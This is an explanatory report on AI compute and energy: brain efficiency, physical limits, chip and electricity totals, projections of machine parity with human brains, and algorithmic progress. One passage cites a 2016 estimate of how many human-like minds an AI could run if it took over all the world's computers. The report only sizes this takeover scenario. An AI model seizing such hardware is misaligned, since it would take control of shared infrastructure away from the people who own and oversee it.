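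The more important objections accept that the brain is efficient but deny that this holds AI back much. A brain has to run on what its owner eats, but a data centre can use a thousand times more power if the results are worth it. Critics compared brains and AI to birds and airliners. A bird flies further on a given amount of energy, but an airliner burns cheap fuel and crosses an ocean in hours. Cannell himself estimates that a thousand graphics chips could run a thousand copies of a brain-sized model at about 1 kilowatt each, or roughly $900 a year per copy at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Supporting a person also takes more power than the 20 watts the brain uses. By one critic's figures, the American food system uses about 500 gigawatts, or 1,500 watts per person, the same as an H100-equivalent.

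More power can also make a machine think faster. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while chips run about a million times faster. Cannell calculates that a brain-like machine using 10 watts at the brain's pace would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster. A 10-megawatt machine the size of a brain would become hotter than the surface of the Sun, but the machine can be larger, and pumped coolant can carry its heat to a bigger surface. Ten megawatts is only a hundredth of what a gigawatt data centre draws. Memory is a harder problem. Cannell thinks a brain-sized model needs a thousand present-day chips just to hold its connections. He says the owner then gets a thousand copies thinking at normal speed rather than one copy thinking a thousand times faster.

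Cannell's calculation also assumes the brain's algorithm, although a different one might need far fewer operations. Brains recognise objects in about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for only about a dozen steps in sequence. Evolution therefore couldn't have found an algorithm that needs a thousand quick steps, even if it took far fewer operations in total. One critic compared this to programming a computer to calculate a sine, which requires an enormous table of stored values if the answer is due in two clock ticks but almost no memory if it is due in 200.

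In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that a gaming PC from 2023 could run a human-level AI, and only 85 per cent for one from 2033. In his view, a decade of better hardware matters much less than finding the right algorithm. Cannell replies that artificial neural networks trained on images develop features much like those in the brain's visual system, which suggests that both have found something close to the best method. This is some evidence about vision, but much weaker evidence about planning or scientific research.

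### How far software and hardware could go together

Forethought has tried to estimate how much effective compute could grow before software, chip design and chip production reach their physical limits. The note, which Forethought describes as rough, ignores laws, costs and diminishing returns.

For software, Forethought compares an AI's training with a human childhood. A person's brain does about 10^24 operations while growing up, and Forethought assumed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10^29. If an operation in the machine is as useful as one in the brain, the brain learns 100,000 times more efficiently, so software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. Learning could also be more efficient than it is in the brain, because people spend little of their lives studying, they could learn from much better material, and evolution didn't select for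 the best algorithm. Forethought adds four to ten orders of magnitude for this, based on separate work by Davidson and Houlden. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

Twelve orders of magnitude would give one chip the effective compute of a trillion chips running today's software. But the figure depends heavily on two guesses. If the calculation starts from the 10^26 operations that Ostrovsky gives for a recent frontier model, the gap between machine and brain is two orders of magnitude instead of five, and the midpoint falls from twelve to nine. The extra four to ten orders of magnitude for beating the brain are harder to check, because nobody has built a learner that beats it on all kinds of tasks. Measurements of how quickly algorithms have improved don't show where the improvement will end.

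Forethought uses Epoch's estimate that better chip design could make current technology 200 times more energy-efficient, a gain of about two orders of magnitude. Approaching the Landauer limit, assuming ten erased bits per operation, would bring the total gain to about six orders of magnitude. Forethought's gap to the limit is smaller than 26 million-fold because it starts from 10^13 operations per joule, several times better than an H100.

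It estimates the limit on chip production from how much energy chips could use. It put AI's share of world electricity at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent and suggested this might rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase humanity's energy supply about 3,000 times. Together, these would increase the energy available for AI about 300,000 times, or about five orders of magnitude. Part of the hundredfold rise has already happened, since 0.3 per cent of world electricity is about 10 gigawatts and AI computing now draws tens of gigawatts. Capturing all of the Sun's output in space would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

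The three estimates multiply, so their orders of magnitude add, for a total of 23 with energy captured on Earth and 32 with the whole Sun's energy. If software contributed only three orders of magnitude, the total on Earth would still be 14. These totals are a poor guide to what an AI could do in any particular decade, but they make it hard to argue that physics alone keeps machines near human ability.

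### Sunlight and waste heat

Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere. The Earth intercepts it over a disc of 1.27×10^14 square metres, for a total of about 1.7×10^17 watts. This is nearly 9,000 times humanity's primary energy use of about 2×10^13 watts, or 20 terawatts.

Nobody could use all of that sunlight, because the planet reflects about 30 per cent of it and solar panels turn only around a fifth of what hits them into electricity. Sunlight at ground level averages about 180 watts per square metre over day and night, so panels on 1 per cent of the Earth's land would produce roughly 50 terawatts. That is more than the 18 terawatts needed to run three times humanity's computing power on current hardware. Forethought's 3,000-fold increase would require about half of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, leaving far less for crops, forests and other life.

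The limit on power from other sources is lower. All the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. Fossil fuels, nuclear power and electricity beamed from space add heat that the Earth would not otherwise have received. Solar panels on the ground add much less, because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway.

The Earth's surface is about 5×10^14 square metres, so 5×10^14 watts of added heat is 1 watt per square metre. Climate scientists expect a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps nearly 4 watts per square metre, to warm the planet by about 3°C in the long run. At that rate, 1 watt per square metre causes about 0.8°C of warming. Today's energy use adds 0.04 watts per square metre, which causes about 0.03°C of warming, in addition to the much greater warming caused by carbon dioxide from burning fuels.

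With current chips, 5×10^14 watts could run about 670 billion brain-equivalents, more than 80 for every person alive. If each brain-equivalent takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the same power would run slightly fewer than one per person. The heat limit therefore matters to the comparison with humanity only if matching a brain turns out to take a great deal of computing and chips don't improve.

The table shows how long it would take to reach each limit at past rates of progress. Ho and colleagues report that the efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. For energy, the table uses a growth rate of 2 per cent a year, close to the pace of recent decades.

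| Limit | Room left | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible CMOS chips | 200 times an H100 | About 21 years from 2022 |
| Landauer limit, ten bits per operation | 26 million times an H100 | About 66 years from 2022 |
| 1 W per square metre of waste heat | 25 times current energy use | About 160 years |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | Nearly 9,000 times current energy use | About 460 years |

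Only the CMOS limit is likely to constrain computing within decades. Chips would reach it between about 2037 and 2049, allowing for uncertainty in the limit. The other limits could be reached sooner if AI took over designing chips and building power plants. If the power used by AI data centres kept doubling every year from 30 gigawatts, it would pass humanity's current energy use in about nine years and reach the waste-heat limit in about 14. Its growth would have to slow long before then unless people or machines learned to build power plants and chip factories far faster than today.

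### Dettmers and Fu on whether hardware has stopped improving

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the important limits are much closer. In December 2025 he argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) that people who expect superintelligence treat computing as abstract and forget that it happens in physical machines.

His main concern is memory. A chip has to move data to its arithmetic circuits, and shrinking transistors reduces the energy needed for arithmetic much faster than the energy needed to move data. Figures collected by Ho and colleagues support this concern. Fetching a 16-bit number from external memory takes roughly 500 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation. Chips offset this by reusing each fetched number many times. Ho and colleagues' estimate of how much CMOS can still improve assumes mostly short wires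 inside the arithmetic unit, so real chips may stop improving before they reach a 200-fold gain.

Dettmers says that graphics chips stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. He says later gains came from one-off changes such as faster memory and less precise numbers, and that precision, now down to 4 bits, can't usefully go much lower. He expects gains from better connections between chips in a rack to end in 2026 or 2027. He also argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to supply that growth cheaply, but now companies have to pay for it, so he predicted that scaling would last only one or two more years. For the same reason, he thinks a superintelligence could fill gaps in what people know how to do but couldn't set off runaway improvement.

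Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, published a reply the same month. He is also a vice-president at Together AI, which sells access to AI chips. According to Together AI's summary, *Research POV* (2025), he argued that companies waste most of the computing power they have. Leading training runs use about 20 per cent of their chips' rated speed, and inference often uses less than 10 per cent. He also pointed out that developers had trained the models of the time on older hardware, so the effects of the newest clusters, with more than 100,000 chips each, had yet to appear.

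The two disagree more about what engineers can achieve than about the facts. Utilisation is low partly because of the memory problem Dettmers describes, since chips can't calculate while they wait for data. Better software can reduce the waiting but can't remove it. Well-run training clusters reach 35 to 50 per cent, so raising utilisation from 20 per cent to that level would roughly double the useful work. Inference could improve more, perhaps by a factor of ten. In their joint appearance on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both men urged listeners to use AI agents in their work, and Fu said that agents could already help write the specialised low-level code that makes chips run faster.

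Dettmers makes a reasonable case that progress will become more expensive, but he doesn't derive a physical limit that rules out AGI. His estimate of "one or two more years" depends on how much companies will pay for chips and power. AI computing uses well under 1 per cent of humanity's energy, and newer chips still do more operations per watt. His definition of AGI is stricter than most because it includes physical work by robots. He compares the limit on machines to one on human brains, which he thinks can't grow larger because a pregnant woman couldn't eat enough to feed both her own brain and her baby's. Data centres aren't limited in this way, because their owners can connect more power plants.

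## Compute and energy of machines and people: current totals and projections

Data-centre owners have been adding chips and power very quickly, and they can keep adding more. By most estimates, machines still have far less computing power than people. If chip sales keep growing as they have since 2024, machines will catch up in the early 2030s. But catching up would take about ten times the electricity that forecasters expect all data centres to use in 2030.

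### Counting AI chips

Chip companies don't publish full sales figures, so researchers have to estimate them. The most complete public count is *AI Chip Sales*, a database that covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It comes from Epoch AI, the research group behind Ho and colleagues' work on chip efficiency. Epoch AI usually starts with a company's reported quarterly revenue, uses analysts' estimates and press reports to split it between chip models, and divides each model's share by its likely price. For the last quarter of 2023, it estimates that Nvidia sold about 420,000 H100s and closely related H200s (with a range of 356,000 to 501,000) at around $25,000 each, or $10.6 billion in all.

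The estimates for Nvidia are the most reliable, because the company has disclosed total shipments of its two main recent chip generations. Amazon discloses much less about its Trainium chips, so those estimates are the least reliable.

Epoch then converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s, while the H20, a slower chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15. Peak speed is an imperfect guide to useful work, since chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data.

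In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A fuller estimate for the end of 2025 raised the total to about 20 million, or 4×10^22 FLOP/s. The five companies had sold roughly 20 million chips by then, so the average chip was about as fast as one H100.

Some of these chips weren't running yet, because new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. The total also includes retired chips, though most of the stock is too new for this to matter much. But it leaves out chips from smaller makers such as Cerebras and Groq, as well as all the world's phones, laptops and ordinary servers.

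Growth has slowed since the boom that followed ChatGPT. Total capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, but that average includes 2023, when quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year. Since 2024, quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these could be noise or a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

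Newer figures still show very fast growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second quarter and a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Epoch also found that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on links between chips, so operations per second understate how much more of this work the newest hardware can do.

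AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the stock would grow 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027, with chips getting 1.35 times better each year and factories making 1.65 times as many. That growth rate implies about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to Epoch's figure of 20 million. If additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock will reach about 53 million at the end of 2026 and 137 million a year later, somewhat ahead of the forecast.

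### Electricity for chips and data centres

All the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts to run at once. Epoch AI gets this figure by multiplying the number of chips of each type by their rated power, the most a chip can draw for a sustained period, and then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and losses. The 2.5 comes from the design of one recent Nvidia system and fits a separate finding that chips account for about 40 per cent of the power used in AI data centres. Epoch's notes on its sales database give a rougher multiplier of about two, which would lower the total to 24 gigawatts.

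Actual consumption is lower, because chips don't always run at full load. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that AI-focused data centres used 155 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, an average of 18 gigawatts. This is compatible with Epoch's 30 gigawatts, the total capacity of all chips sold by the end of December, because the IEA's figure is an average over a year in which the stock of compute tripled.

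The IEA estimated that all data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) reports the IEA's estimate for 2025 as 485 TWh, about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. Two-thirds of that still went to services such as email, streaming and online banking.

The Energy Institute, which publishes a widely used yearly review of energy statistics, gives a much higher figure of 788 TWh for 2025. Its data come from S&P Global and include cryptocurrency mining, which probably uses 150 to 200 TWh and which the IEA leaves out. The rest of the gap seems to arise because S&P starts from the capacity of installed equipment and assumes a rate of use, while the IEA tries to estimate consumption more directly. Neither explains its method in enough detail for readers to judge which figure is more accurate.

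The next table compares these totals with the energy use of eight billion people. Energy statistics don't count the food that bodies run on, so the two human rows are separate from the primary energy in the last row.

| | Energy in a year | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 155 TWh | 18 GW |
| All AI chips sold through 2025, at full load | 260 TWh | 30 GW |
| All data centres, 2025 (IEA) | 485 TWh | 55 GW |
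| All human brains, at 12 to 20 W | 840 to 1,400 TWh | 96 to 160 GW |
| All human bodies, at 100 W | 7,000 TWh | 800 GW |
| World electricity, 2025 | 31,800 TWh | 3,600 GW |
| World primary energy, 2024 | 177,000 TWh | 20,200 GW |

AI data centres already use between a tenth and a fifth as much power as all human brains. The IEA expects all data centres to use 945 TWh a year by 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts, which is within the estimated range for all human brains.

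If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, current hardware needs nearly 40 times as much power as a brain to do the same computation. Machines' share of the world's computing is therefore much smaller than their share of the power used for it.

### Altman's comparison with raising a child

In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the way people talk about AI's energy use. He said it also takes a lot of energy to "train a human", since a person needs about 20 years of life and food before becoming useful. He thought it fairer to compare the energy a trained model and a person each use to answer a question.

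A person who uses 100 watts of food energy consumes 17.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. Our World in Data cites an estimate of 0.31 TWh for training Grok 4, a large model that xAI released in 2025. By that estimate, the training run took as much energy as feeding 18,000 people from birth to age 20. The number of people depends heavily on what one counts as a person's energy use.

| Energy counted for each person | Over 20 years | People per training run |
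|---|---|---|
| The brain alone, 20 W | 3.5 MWh | 88,000 |
| The whole body, 100 W | 17.5 MWh | 18,000 |
| The American food system, 1,500 W | 263 MWh | 1,200 |
| An average share of world primary energy, 2,500 W | 440 MWh | 700 |

Altman's comparison favours AI much more when it accounts for copying, because all copies of a model share one training run, while each engineer has to be raised separately. If a million copies of Grok 4 are running, each copy's share of the training energy is 310 kilowatt-hours, about one fifty-seventh of the food energy a person consumes by age 20.

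If the right software existed and one copy needed 10^15 FLOP/s, running it would draw about 750 watts on current hardware, compared with 100 for a human body. The extra 650 watts would cancel out the energy saved on training in three years. The gap per hour of work is smaller, because the copy could work day and night. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year uses about 440 watt-hours of food energy per hour worked, compared with 750 watt-hours of electricity for the machine.

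Whether an AI or a person uses less energy to answer a question depends on the question. A short chatbot query takes about 0.3 watt-hours, which a human body uses in 11 seconds, and few people could write a decent answer that fast. The IEA estimates that an AI agent uses around 50 watt-hours to reason through a task, which is half an hour of a person's energy. The agent therefore uses less energy only if a person would need more than half an hour for the same task.

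These comparisons also count a worker's food as energy used for the work. But people eat whether or not they are employed, so when a machine takes over a task, its electricity adds to the world's energy use without reducing the energy needed to feed people. Altman's figures are useful for judging whether a person or a machine is more efficient, but not whether there is enough energy for both.

### The human share of compute

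The human share of compute is the computing power of all brains divided by that of all brains and machines together. With eight billion people, a brain-equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 million H100-equivalents, it was:

**8×10^24 / (8×10^24 + 4×10^22) = 99.5%**

Machines reach parity when their total computing power equals that of all human brains. If the stock of chips has to grow by a factor of R and multiplies by g each year, this takes ln R / ln g years. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, parity requires 4 billion H100-equivalents, which is 200 times the stock at the end of 2025, so R is 200. The table counts years from that date and holds the population at eight billion.

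| FLOP/s per brain | H100-equivalents for parity | Human share, end of 2025 | Parity at 2.5 times a year | Parity at 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 40 million | 67% | 2026 | 2026 |
| 10^15 | 4 billion | 99.5% | 2031 | 2030 |
| 10^17 | 400 billion | 99.995% | 2036 | 2034 |

The estimated shares differ widely, but computing power is growing so fast that the estimated dates of parity fall within about ten years of each other. On the lowest estimate, machines probably overtook people in the second half of 2026, at least if we count chips still waiting to be installed. If that estimate is right, nobody noticed when machines reached parity, which suggests that raw computing power alone doesn't change much.

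The slower growth since 2024 moves the central date by about a year, from 2030 to 2031. Epoch's estimate could be off by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction, which would move the date by less than six months. Uncertainty about the brain affects the date far more than uncertainty about the number of chips.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts did a version of this calculation ten years earlier, in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (Grace, 2016). She estimated how many human-like minds an AI could run if it took over all the world's computers. She put the world's hardware at 2×10^20 FLOP/s or somewhat more, and used estimates of the brain's computing power that ranged from 3×10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s. At the median of 10^18, the computers could run between a hundred and a thousand minds. Even the most favourable estimate gave fewer than 100 million. She compared the median result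 to what a company like Facebook could get by spending a few hundred million dollars a year on wages.

Grace assumed that hardware would grow by 25 per cent a year. On her most plausible assumptions, it still hadn't caught up with the world's population after 50 years, though she warned against trusting projections that long. At 25 per cent a year, 2×10^20 would have grown to about 1.6×10^21 by the end of 2025. The AI chips alone had 25 times that, partly because the figure counts 8-bit operations, which are easier than those usually counted in 2016.

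If a human brain performs 10^18 FLOP/s, which is Grace's median estimate, the chips sold through 2025 have the computing power of 40,000 people. If it performs 10^15 FLOP/s, they have the computing power of 40 million people, roughly the population of Canada.

### Whether there is enough power for parity

Twenty million H100-equivalents need 30 gigawatts, so at current efficiency 4 billion would need 6 terawatts. That is more than the 3.6 terawatts of electricity the world generates.

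Chips keep getting more efficient, which lowers that figure. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the improvement as about 40 per cent a year, but also as a doubling every 2.7 years, which is only 29 per cent a year. Across that range, the power needed for parity in 2031 falls to between 0.9 and 1.4 terawatts.

Even 1 terawatt would be more than a quarter of the electricity the world generates today. It is over nine times the 108 gigawatts that the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030, and almost 20 times the 53 gigawatts it expects for AI-focused ones. World electricity generation rose by about 800 TWh between 2024 and 2025, or 91 gigawatts on average. To add 1 terawatt for AI by late 2031, generation would have to grow by nearly twice that amount every year, even if AI used all the new electricity.

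The trend in chip sales and the IEA's power forecast can't both be right. They lead to very different human shares at the end of 2030, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per brain and chips that improve by 29 to 40 per cent a year.

| Assumption | Power for AI | H100-equivalents | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA projection for AI-focused data centres | 53 GW | 130 to 190 million | 95 to 97% |
| All projected data-centre power goes to AI | 108 GW | 260 to 390 million | 91 to 94% |
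| Chip sales keep growing 2.5 times a year | 600 to 900 GW | 2.2 billion | 65% |

The IEA's projection looks low. It assumes that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple in five years, or grow about 25 per cent a year. If chip sales stay on trend through 2026, AI capacity will reach around 60 gigawatts by the end of that year, more than the average power use the IEA projects for 2030. Capacity is higher than consumption because chips take time to install and don't always run at full load, but sales would still have to slow sharply and soon for the projection to hold. Our World in Data also notes that some consider the IEA among the most conservative forecasters of AI demand.

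The chip trend looks too high for 2030 because it would need up to a quarter of the world's present electricity within five years, and an enormous amount of money. The most likely outcome is between that trend and the IEA's projection. People would then still hold most of the world's computing power in 2030 if a brain is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s. At 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, they would hold only about a fifth even under the IEA's projection.

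### Memory and packaging

Memory supply, as well as power, could slow this growth. In late 2025, high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production. This fast memory sits beside an AI chip's processor, holds the numbers it is working on, and is the most expensive part of the chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. A Micron executive said in December 2025 that the gap between demand and supply was the worst he had seen in 25 years.

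According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. They used only about 12 per cent of the most advanced processor production. AI companies can get more processors by outbidding phone makers for factory time, but they already buy nearly all of the memory and packaging, so manufacturers have to build new production lines to supply more. Memory makers have also switched capacity from other products to AI, and in 2025 memory became more expensive for phones, cars and games consoles.

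A shortage like this delays growth rather than limiting it permanently, because manufacturers know how to make more memory and have a strong incentive to do so. But production can grow only as fast as the slowest part of the supply chain allows. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from one company, TSMC, mainly in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. An earthquake or war that disrupted either company could stop growth.

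### Money

Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70 per cent a year. If total spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 8 per cent of today's world output.

Epoch doubts that this can happen unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on buildings and equipment was on course to exceed what they earn from their operations by the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up their savings. An Epoch study of Anthropic nevertheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading AI companies, because their revenue was growing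 fast enough to attract investors. Hourly rental prices for AI chips also rose by about 30 per cent in 2026, so customers wanted more compute than they could get.

Compute would keep growing even if spending stayed flat, because chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. If spending stayed at its 2026 level and this improvement continued, the stock would reach about 320 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, leaving people with 93 per cent of compute at the central value. Parity would come around 2039 instead of 2031. The power needed per dollar of chips has hardly changed, so AI would still need about 30 more gigawatts every year.

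### Grid connections and on-site gas

Companies can build a large data centre and have it running in under two years, but the IEA warned in 2025 that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and that grid problems could delay about a fifth of planned data centres. The problem is worst where data centres cluster. They use about 5 per cent of electricity in the United States, but more than a quarter in Virginia and more than 20 per cent in Ireland.

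Planned data-centre capacity far exceeds what is operating. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion building programme, should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. In April 2026 it had 0.3 gigawatts in operation, though construction was under way at six more American sites. Even so, the record for power capacity in a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

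Epoch argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, partly because AI companies can afford to pay a lot for it. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost of an H100 and five years of power by only about 9 per cent, on Ho and colleagues' figures, while an unused chip earns nothing. Companies can also spread the work across the country. Epoch has sketched a 10-gigawatt training run that could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, so that no single grid has to supply all the power.

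Many data centre owners avoid the wait for grid power by burning gas on site. xAI used portable gas turbines to start its first data centre in Memphis before the grid could fully supply it. Turbines have now become scarce too. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large turbines, said in December 2025 that it expected to end the year with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts. It planned to produce around 20 gigawatts a year from mid-2026, so a new customer could wait about four years. Smaller turbines, gas engines, fuel cells and solar panels with batteries are available sooner, but they usually cost more or need more land.

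On-site gas can plausibly add tens of gigawatts by 2030, enough to exceed the IEA's projection, but it can't supply the terawatt needed for parity. At 20 gigawatts a year, GE Vernova would need 50 years to make the turbines for a terawatt, even if it sold to no one else.

### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to run chips without the grid by putting them in space. In the right orbit, a solar panel is in sunlight almost all the time and produces seven or eight times as much energy as it would on the ground. A satellite also radiates its waste heat away from the Earth, so warming would not limit its power use as it does at the surface.

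Google announced its version, Project Suncatcher, in November 2025. Groups of satellites would carry Google's own AI chips and exchange data by laser, flying within a few hundred metres of each other to keep the links fast enough. The company planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027. It calculated that launch costs must fall to around $200 a kilogram for the idea to compete with power on the ground, and thought this could happen by the mid-2030s.

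In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. He said that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts of AI capacity annually. All the world's rockets currently lift a few thousand tonnes a year.

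Whether this makes economic sense depends on launch prices. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt, an H100-equivalent that needs 1.5 kilowatts weighs 15 kilograms. At Google's target of $200 a kilogram, launching it would cost $3,000, about as much as powering it on Earth for five years. At $2,000 a kilogram, which is closer to present prices, launching it would cost $30,000, as much as an H100 itself.

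Heat is harder to get rid of in space because there is no air or water to carry it away. A radiator at 57°C gives off about 1,200 watts per square metre from its two sides, so one gigawatt of computing needs a little over 0.8 square kilometres of radiator and about 3.7 square kilometres of ordinary solar panels. This is physically possible, but nobody has built anything close to that size in orbit. Failed chips are also hard to replace there, and radiation damages electronics, especially memory.

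Orbital data centres would need the same scarce chips and memory as those on the ground. If Google's timetable is right, they will come too late to affect the 2030 or 2031 dates for parity. Even at Musk's 100 gigawatts a year, putting a terawatt into orbit would take ten years.

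## How much an AI can improve on a fixed amount of hardware

If chip production stopped, AI data centres would keep using about the same amount of electricity, but the AI running in them could still improve. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations, and a company can give its best model more computing time on the problems it cares about most. The effect of a limit on chips or power would depend on how far these methods can go. Estimates of the yearly gain from better software range from about 1.5-fold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things.

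### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a result and track how much compute it takes to reach it in later years. Hernandez and Brown did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), using the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less compute, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year. They warned that this figure could greatly understate progress, because it only counts reductions in the compute needed to do something that was already possible.

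Progress in language models is harder to track because new models soon get nearly full marks on any given test. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) therefore fitted a statistical model to hundreds of systems built between 2012 and 2023, and found that the training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, or roughly 22,000-fold over the whole period.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They gave each model a capability score and each test a difficulty score, and chose the scores that best predicted the models' actual marks. They then separated the effect of compute from the effect of better algorithms with this formula:

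**C = k × ln F + b**

- C is the model's capability score.
- F is the compute used to train it.
- k is how much capability rises with compute.
- b is the quality of the algorithms.

Comparing models of different sizes that the same company had trained in the same way gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

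The weak point is k, because only three families of models had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. The first two give yearly gains of five and four times, but Llama 3.1 gives 20 times. When k is lower, the formula has compute accounting for less of the improvement and algorithms for more. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no improvement to 50 times a year.

Based on the same data, better algorithms alone would raise capability by roughly 0.3 units a year if training runs stopped growing. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year when compute was growing too, which is about the size of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5. By this estimate, a freeze on training compute would cut the pace of progress nearly in half. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* similarly assumes that compute and software have each contributed half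 of recent progress.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what is called algorithmic progress could instead come from better training data. The distinction would matter little under a freeze on chips, because developers could keep improving their data.

### Catching up with the best models

After one company builds an AI with a new level of ability, other developers usually find a way to match it with less compute. How quickly they do this determines how soon a small data centre can produce an AI that only the largest could produce before.

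*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, it tracks the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year for the median score and 57-fold a year on a weighted average. MIRI expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent chance of a fall between 2-fold and 200-fold.

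Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers know the goal is reachable. They can also use a strong model to generate training data for a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

The results for individual scores in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold a year. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone study, took this as a sign that the method is unreliable. He also argued that it overstates progress because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests, and many of them use extra compute on each answer, which training figures leave out. But he agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up. When the two sides compared forecasts for one level of ability, his implied that the compute needed to reach it would fall 13-fold in a year, which is close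 to MIRI's forecast.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models with modern improvements removed and measured how much more compute the models needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate reductions. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

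The rest of the gain seems to depend on scale. In 2017 a design called the Transformer began to replace the LSTM, until then a standard design for language models. To do equally well, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer in the smaller experiments and 29 times as much in the larger ones. Gundlach and his co-authors extended this trend to the training runs of 2023 and got a factor of about 350. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training data multiplied the gain by another 3.7, a factor that also depends on scale. They estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

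By one estimate, every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. As training runs grew, a researcher comparing new models with old ones would record this widening gap as steady algorithmic progress, even if nobody had invented anything since 2017. If training runs stopped growing, that part of the measured progress would stop too. Developers would also find it harder to discover another advance like the Transformer, because a design that is better only at large scale may look no better than existing ones in a small test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also separates advances that depend on compute from those that don't, and reports that some compute-dependent advances barely help small models or even make them worse.

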